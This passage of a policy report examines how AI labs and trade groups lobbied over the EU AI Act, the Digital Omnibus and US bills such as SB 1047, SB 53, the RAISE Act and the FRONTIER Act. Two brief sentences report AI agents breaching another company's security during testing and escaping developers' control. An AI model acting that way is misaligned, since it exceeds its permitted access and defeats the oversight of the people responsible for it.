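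The public also did not clearly lose from every change. Almost any fluent text can appear human, so the amendment could have put a program that writes recipes under the same duties as one that ranks job applicants. In its paper, OpenAI also asked that providers be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment, which could well prevent harm. Leufer objected to the rest of the argument. OpenAI described its own safety measures at length and suggested they were a reason not to regulate its models as high risk, but it resisted making those measures law.

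The process does poorly on disclosure. TIME published the paper six days after Parliament's vote, so most citizens couldn't have known about the requests while their representatives were deciding.

The Act that became law in 2024 kept the exemption. It lets companies decide for themselves whether a system used in a sensitive field is exempt from the high-risk label, but they must register any system they exempt in a public database. In 2025 the Commission proposed removing this registration requirement, as two trade associations had asked.

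### The Code of Practice

The AI Act gives little detail on how developers of general-purpose models should carry out their duties, leaving that to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with about 1,000 participants, and their second draft, of December 2024, alarmed the industry. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

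The German parliament's lobbying register contains more detailed objections. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which names no author, opposes compulsory risk assessments by third parties, public reports every six months and precise disclosure of a model's size. It also asks the drafters to replace detailed performance indicators with general objectives. It prefers "independent testing" to the third-party assessments.

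The final Code, published in July 2025, kept outside scrutiny. Developers of the riskiest models must have qualified independent evaluators test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This emphasis on testing is close to the preference stated in the lobbying paper, but many safety researchers also wanted independent tests, so the resemblance is weak evidence that lobbying influenced the text.

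People who followed the drafting disagree about who had the advantage. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages." Tech Policy Press' opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused a few American companies of putting their interests above the views of the other participants. Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had diluted the text. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out. Those conditions give companies a real advantage even without special access, because they can pay specialists to read each draft.

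The US government also put pressure on the Commission, sending it a letter against the Code. If drafters softened a clause that spring, they might have been responding to the US government, the companies or both, and the companies may have encouraged the government to write.

The German lobbying paper also objects on democratic grounds that the draft revived ideas legislators had debated and rejected when they passed the Act. Where legislators had rejected an idea, removing it brought the Code closer to what elected representatives had decided, even if an outside expert would have preferred the stricter version. But dropping a measure that the Act did require would fit Carpenter and Moss's description of corrosive capture. Critics and companies would have to settle clause by clause which case applies.

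Meta refused to sign the final Code, which suggests that it did not get everything it wanted, but its lobbying could still have weakened the text.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the proposals with requests from companies and trade associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) counts eight major changes in that comparison and finds that seven closely match the technology industry's positions. On the eighth, which concerns automated decisions, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concede that insurers'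 lobbying seems to have been decisive.

The most important change for AI was a delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as toys. Meta asked the Commission to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted at least 12 months between the release of guidance, codes or standards and the start of the duties. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, asked for the same interval after the publication of technical standards.

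The table traces DigitalEurope's request through to the law. Its last two columns show how each version would apply to hiring software, assuming the Commission would have confirmed the standards on the day they appeared.

| Text | When high-risk duties start | If standards appear on January 1, 2027 | If standards appear on June 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | August 2, 2026; August 2, 2027 for products | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
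| DigitalEurope's request (2025) | "at least 12 months after relevant harmonised standards are published" | January 1, 2028 or later | June 1, 2029 or later |
| Commission's proposal (November 2025) | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready (12 for products), and by December 2, 2027 at the latest (August 2, 2028 for products) | July 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
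| Law in force (July 2026) | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for products | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

The Commission adopted the request's central idea, that the duties should not apply until the standards were ready. But it shortened the delay for uses such as hiring and set a final deadline so that an unfinished standard could not postpone the duties forever. Parliament and the member states then dropped the link to standards and kept the deadlines as fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives July 27 as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the first duties would have begun.

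Industry got a delay of 16 months for the first group of uses and 12 months for the second, but not the open-ended rule that DigitalEurope wanted or the general pause that Meta wanted. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, though none of the requests in the comparison included such a ban.

The Commission's reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a company making hiring software would have had to guess how much testing was enough. The trade associations made the same argument. It is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether 16 months of less protection for job applicants was justified. The Commission could have kept the original date for duties that need no technical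 standard, such as keeping records of how a system performs.

The timing makes company influence more plausible. Companies had pressed for a delay in the summer of 2025, and the Commission replied that there would be none for the time being, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission proposed one about four months later. In the meantime, the standards were still missing, and companies, trade associations and the Trump administration kept lobbying. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the digital industry as a whole now spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The change of position therefore has at least two good explanations, since officials could have seen a practical problem and also found it easier to admit because powerful companies and a foreign government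 wanted them to.

The Good Lobby criticizes the Commission for skipping public consultation and an impact assessment. Many of the industry papers in the comparison were responses to an open call for evidence, which opponents could also answer. But the call came before the proposal, so nobody could comment on the actual wording, and without an impact assessment the public had no official estimate of how much the delay would harm people affected by high-risk systems. The Good Lobby's complaint about accountability is reasonable even if every industry request was sound.

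### Why the same words can have different origins

Two of the privacy proposals show that a match between a submission and an official text can misleadingly suggest copying. The Commission proposed that data about a person should not count as personal for a company that can't identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used." DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for something very similar for data in which a code replaces a person's name.

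But both had older texts to draw on. The phrase about reasonably likely means has been in the GDPR's preamble since 2016, and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains that the proposal was also meant to reflect a recent ruling by the European Court of Justice. A common source could account for much of the resemblance, but not all of it, because the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal clearly went beyond what the court had decided. Signs of lobbying are best looked for in the part of the proposal that exceeds the ruling.

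The other proposal concerned people's right to see the data a company holds about them. In August 2025, Google had asked Germany's government to support letting companies refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort. Germany then pressed for limits on the right, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse when a person "abuses" it for purposes other than data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl present the Commission's proposal as a Google request. Both versions weaken the same clause, but the Commission's is based on the person's motives rather than the effort required of the company. Its wording is closer to an argument that Ola, a ride-hailing company, had used in court against drivers who wanted records about their work. Google may have helped put the subject on the agenda without supplying the text.

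These comparisons also have a selection problem. The two groups began with changes the Commission had proposed and then looked for companies that wanted them. An industry that makes hundreds of requests will usually have asked for something similar to any given change. Official texts are also unstable. Andrew Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* measured how much American agencies rewrite rules between proposal and final version.

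Suppose officials adopt 30% of all requests for reasons of their own, and a trade association makes 40 requests. On average, 12 will match the final text even if nobody read the association's paper. A report that listed only those 12 would seem to be strong evidence of influence. Researchers could avoid this mistake by recording every request, including those that failed, and doing the same for consumer groups, trade unions and small companies. If consumer groups also got 12 out of 40, the comparison would show no advantage for industry. Industry probably had an advantage if they got only two, although that might be because companies were better at asking for things officials already intended to do.

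The most useful evidence that a clause came from a company's submission would be a detail that is hard to explain otherwise, such as an unusual number, an invented term or a drafting error that appears first in the company's paper and then in the law. A phrase every privacy lawyer knows is much weaker evidence. If the clause instead reflects reasoning that officials and the company share, officials should have raised the same problem in their own assessments before the company wrote to them, and people with nothing to gain should find the argument convincing.

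For the high-risk delay, those records would be the Commission's internal drafts and meeting notes between July and November 2025. If officials were drafting a postponement before the trade associations filed their papers, because the standards were late, the companies probably changed less than their critics believe. If the first draft came after those papers and used DigitalEurope's 12 months, and officials shortened the interval later, the case for influence would be much stronger.

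## What companies asked for and what American lawmakers enacted

American legislatures publish each version of a bill with its date, so readers can see when a clause changed and what a company had asked for by then. Between 2024 and 2026, the labs took positions on safety bills in California, New York and Illinois, and on repeated federal attempts to override such laws. Most disputes were over the same few questions: whether outsiders must audit a lab, how large the fines are, and whether the government may act before anyone has been hurt.

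### SB 1047: a lab changes a bill that fails anyway

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms," such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. They would also have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could have sued a developer over poor precautions before any harm occurred. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

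On July 23, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It mainly asked that the bill drop most enforcement before harm occurred and instead hold a developer liable if a catastrophe happened and the developer's own safety plan had fallen short. It also asked him to remove the Frontier Model Division and a rule requiring operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities.

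An Assembly committee amended the bill on August 15. The amendments removed the division and the perjury clause, and lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." They allowed the attorney general to seek penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The rule for computing clusters stayed in the bill. Wiener said he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

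This is the best evidence from the American cases that a lab changed a bill. The matching change came within four weeks of Anthropic's request, and the sponsor named the company. The main change also lowered protection, because the state could no longer penalize a careless developer until something had gone wrong or was about to. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials would be enforcing guesses. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. If a lab worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners could lose at most $100 billion.

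Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. OpenAI opposed even the amended version. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on August 21 that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any of the bill's provisions.

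Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California had a role where AI affected national security and might have to act alone if Congress didn't. His stated reasons give little support to the idea that OpenAI's letter led to the veto. Politicians don't always state their real reasons, and Newsom had publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on the industry. But even if he was responding to pressure, it could have come from others, since venture capital investors and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

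SB 1047 does not fit well with the argument, made by defenders of such amendments, that passing any law often requires weakening it. The senate passed the stronger text almost unanimously, and the governor vetoed the bill even after it was weakened. Wiener may still have needed the concessions to get it through the Assembly.

### SB 53: disclosure instead of liability

Wiener introduced his next bill in early 2025, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency, Wiener amended the bill to require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. That version also required outside audits starting in 2030. Unlike SB 1047, it did not set a legal standard of care for preventing harm.

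OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In an August letter that did not mention the bill by name, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea. If California designates a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own, a developer can follow that standard instead. OpenAI welcomed the law's "critical path toward harmonization," and Representative Doris Matsui (2025) later quoted its statement in a letter against federal preemption.

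Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In its endorsement, quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*, the company cited "lessons learned from California's previous attempt." Amodei later said that he preferred a federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for one.

That same month, legislators removed the audits. This left SB 53 with less protection than the July text but more than having no law. Companies had fought audit requirements elsewhere, but no public letter links the deletion to a particular lab. The argument that a bill had to be weakened to pass is stronger here than for SB 1047, because the governor who vetoed a bill with liability signed one based on disclosure a year later.

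Other states followed a similar pattern. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. This could mean that sponsors learned what could pass, or that what could pass depended on what the industry would tolerate. Telling these apart would require knowing whether SB 53 would have failed with an audit requirement. An audit requirement passed in Illinois the next year with hardly any opposition, which suggests that audits were politically possible, at least by then.

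In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. For SB 53, that is accurate only if support includes praise after the bill became law. OpenAI's later conduct is more consistent with the claim. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53. Fortune also reported that an expert suspected OpenAI might want regulation to shield it from competitors.

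One rule OpenAI wanted would require developers to promptly notify any organization whose security their models had breached during development or testing. It would have covered an incident the month before, when OpenAI's own agents breached the security of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The rule would close a gap, since a break-in that kills nobody and does limited damage may not meet the definition of a catastrophe. Proposing it would also let OpenAI help write a rule that others were likely to demand anyway.

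### The RAISE Act: rewritten at signing

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark wrote publicly that the bill was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, rejected the criticism. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which few small companies could afford.

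New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the next year. The agreed amendments removed the prohibition on deployment, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The 72-hour deadline stayed in place, and New York also created an office to oversee the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but still asked for a federal law.

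Two of these changes closely match Clark's objections to the fines and the burden on small companies. But both also match SB 53, the California law Hochul used as her model, which has a maximum fine of $1 million and the same revenue threshold. The industry had asked for consistent state rules, and about a week before she signed, President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Hochul therefore had several reasons to choose the California text, and the public record doesn't show that a request from any one lab was decisive.

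New York's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if it found an unreasonable risk. The amended version mainly requires a developer to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report what goes wrong, so a developer with lenient rules could legally release the same model. The change gave New York a law that companies can follow alongside California's, and it may have avoided a veto. But Hochul never said publicly that she would have vetoed the original, so nobody can know whether the legislature had to give up the prohibition to get the bill signed.

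### Illinois: OpenAI backs two different bills

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited when people could sue AI developers over large-scale harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would have protected developers that published their safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published its reports could therefore have escaped liability for harm caused by carelessness.

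Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill that summer, SB 315. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents within 72 hours and undergo an independent audit every year. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the annual audit requirement as the first in the country and says that New York required only one audit. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported in May that the bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

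OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards to guide them. This is the clearest American case of leading labs backing a stricter rule than an industry group wanted, but it doesn't show that the labs caused the rule to pass. The bill passed one chamber 110 to 0, with more votes than it needed, although the labs' support may be one reason so few legislators opposed it.

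OpenAI's support for both bills is consistent, since a company could reasonably accept audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits, a trade close to the one Ball proposed. But the bills affect the public very differently. An audit can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, while a limit on liability reduces what victims can recover and gives the developer less reason to be careful.

Legislators also softened SB 315 before passing it. According to Particle News, they left enforcement to the attorney general, with no right for individuals to sue, and amended the bill to postpone its full effect into 2028. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The delay lowers protection for that year but gives auditors time to learn a job that barely exists yet. No available document shows who requested the delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois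 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that SB 315 prevents Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves. The state didn't want Congress to impose the same kind of restriction on Illinois.

### Attempts to override the states

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them. The House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its 2025 budget bill. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption, along with a voluntary partnership between labs and the government. In June, Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument," as Quartz reported. He warned that it would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy as a backstop.

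On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists the opponents as state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Given such broad opposition and such a large margin, Anthropic's essay can hardly have decided the outcome. The vote protected the public's options, since the moratorium would have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It is also a strong counterexample to the belief that wealthy industries usually get what they want. A second attempt at preemption, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

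President Trump then pursued a similar goal without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws officials judge "onerous." An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. The technology industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

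The industry's praise for the order after it was issued doesn't show that companies asked for it. The order still does poorly on accountability. Carpenter and Moss are less suspicious of deregulation when elected legislators carry it out, but in this case legislators had rejected a similar policy five months earlier. The next president could revoke the order in a day, but laws that states had weakened or abandoned because of it would not come back automatically.

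#### Utah

Utah's HB 286 is an example of the pressure working on a Republican legislature. Its sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, is a former Google sales manager. The bill had the same computing threshold as the later FRONTIER Act, and its strictest requirements applied to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. These companies would have had to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors could access, and report incidents within 15 days. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

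A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it himself and will reintroduce it next session.

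The sequence makes it likely that the White House changed the outcome. It is much weaker evidence against the labs, because no published request from a company accompanies the letter. The result also provided less protection than the bill offered, and it can't be defended as a compromise, because the White House suggested no amendment that would have made the bill acceptable. The episode didn't hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

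#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not with frontier safety. It required the systems' developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and so did the Justice Department. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reports.

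This is the only one of these cases in which a lab sued. A lawsuit can change a law without succeeding in court, because legislators who face years of legal costs and an uncertain outcome have a reason to settle by rewriting it. But a rewrite was likely even without a lawsuit, since Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed its start to June 2026. The suits may have affected the rewrite's timing or how much it removed, and legislators' drafts from before xAI sued would be the best evidence on both.

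If EPIC's description is right, the replacement lowered protection for job applicants and borrowers. Notice lets people know that a system is assessing them, which may help them object, but it doesn't require anyone to test the system for discrimination first.

### The FRONTIER Act: from a broad freeze to a narrow one

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included the first text of what became the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies develop AI models.

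OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as proposing "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress would codify what states had already enacted. On June 3, Sam Altman met lawmakers to oppose any requirement for government approval before a model's release, according to CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026). The draft contained no such requirement, but its two sponsors had almost certainly settled that question before he arrived, since the Institute for Law & AI describes the draft as the product of "months of intense negotiation" between them.

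The software industry's trade associations supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, objected to its preemption of state law, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some conservatives also disliked the draft. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

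The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part in July as H.R. 9925. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must also publish and follow a safety plan and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
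- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess it continuously.

An auditor checks whether the developer kept its own promises, while a verifier judges whether those promises are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to stop developing, deploying or using the model. A first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

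The new thresholds partly close the gap left by SB 53's revenue exemption. A lab with $300 million in annual revenue that spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have escaped the June draft's main duties but counts as large under the July text. But the bill still sets minimums for both revenue and spending, so a lab that spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were.

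Clause 9(b) prevents states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The word "new" could mean that SB 53 survives because it came before the federal law, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

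This override covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date. It would replace Illinois's audits with federal ones, and the federal verifiers would have more power than the Illinois auditors. Whether the change increases protection depends largely on how well the Commerce Department does its job, because no state could require better verifiers if officials licensed weak ones.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal to date because it can adapt as the technology changes. No published document shows which of the changes made between June and July a lab requested.

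The negotiation is better evidence than anything in the states for the argument that concessions were needed to pass legislation. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. Many Republicans would not accept new rules for AI companies unless the bill also limited the states, while few Democrats would limit the states without strong federal rules. Each part may have been needed to win support for the other. But combining them also lost votes, including Roy's, so overriding state laws was not simply a concession needed to win a majority.

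### What OpenAI supported

On September 14, 2026, Lehane told one of the bill's sponsors that OpenAI could support the provision on independent verification organizations, though the company did not endorse the whole bill. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that OpenAI had never before backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also reports that the company endorsed the plan for third-party reviews.

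The sponsors had put outside verifiers in their draft in June, so OpenAI's support in September can't have caused their inclusion, though it may have made them harder to remove. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, calling for action on the bill. It reports that he named disclosure and outside audits as measures that both large labs and safety advocates already supported.

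OpenAI's private request matched its public position, as far as anyone can check. Five days before the meeting, Lehane had publicly called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent assessors and another to set standards for AI auditors. He conceded that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. But the account of the meeting is Lehane's own, and he may have raised subjects he didn't report.

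The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is more skeptical, arguing that a wealthy lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would cost OpenAI little and its smaller rivals a lot. The FRONTIER Act's tiers weaken this objection, because the verifiers would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The article also notes that OpenAI has warned against "mission creep" by the states. Lehane wrote that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place," but a federal ceiling would freeze them for the three subjects in clause 9(b). By endorsing one provision, OpenAI avoided having to say publicly whether it also wanted the ceiling.

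### What Anthropic proposed in private

Anthropic's position allows a more direct test, because someone leaked a bill the company had drafted. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) accepted only narrow preemption of state law and stated that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The company added that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

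Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it much weaker overall. The main differences are these:

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | The Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke their licenses. | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. |
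| **Stopping a dangerous model** | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can then challenge. | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court, which owes it no deference. |
| **Updating the rules** | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety plans and reviews them every year. | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. |
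| **State law** | The bill overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. | The override is similar, and also prevents state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. |

The draft was better on some points. Hashim credits its provisions on security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also preferred its rules on auditors' access to information.

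Judging by the two texts, the private request only partly matched the public position. The June framework lists evaluator licensing among the functions a federal law might take over from the states, but the October draft did not include it. The framework would have resolved ambiguity in the states' favor, yet the draft would have removed one of the few ways a state could stop a dangerous model. A legislator who had read only the framework would probably have expected a stricter bill.

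After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made a public statement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints it. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on preemption and to propose requirements for evaluators. He also gave the familiar reason for compromise, that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation.

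The weaker enforcement has at least two possible explanations. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. But the company also had unusual reason to fear an official with the power to halt its models. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, who considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, conceded that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. This concern explains the court's role fairly well, but not why evaluators should certify themselves, since freeing evaluators from standards doesn't protect anyone from a vindictive official.

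The leak also made the process more accountable than Anthropic had made it. Outside critics could object before any legislator introduced the text, and the company agreed to change it. If the draft had stayed private, a member of Congress might have introduced the same wording under their own name, with nothing to show where it came from.

### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On November 19 Trahan released her outline for a revised FRONTIER Act, which would turn clause 9(b) into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

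The floor would provide more protection than the July text, because Illinois could keep its audits and other states could add to them. The election explains this change better than lobbying by either lab, since Trahan will need fewer Republican votes once the new Congress meets in January. State lawmakers and safety groups had been asking for the change since June. The additions on self-improvement are harder to attribute. Anthropic's leaked draft had dealt with automated AI research, and OpenAI had asked for shared measures of progress toward it, so one or both labs may have helped make this part of the bill stricter. But several of the summer's incidents had involved AI agents escaping their developers' control, and legislators could have made the additions in response to news of them.

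Trahan had not published the full text by November 29, Broadband Breakfast reported. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted one harmonized approach. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which could give companies that consistency without stopping states from going further. If federal law set only a minimum, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a lab follows its own plan, while the federal bill would have a licensed verifier judge the plan itself. A court could reasonably find either requirement stricter.

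## Experiments and statistical studies of lobbying and donations

The strongest evidence that money and contacts change what officials do comes from studies of other industries. Some randomized what officials knew about the people asking for a meeting, and others compared thousands of lobbyists and lenders. Researchers cannot use either method on a single bill such as SB 1047. In AI, Tran and colleagues' analysis of public comments could not test whether money or contacts changed what officials did.

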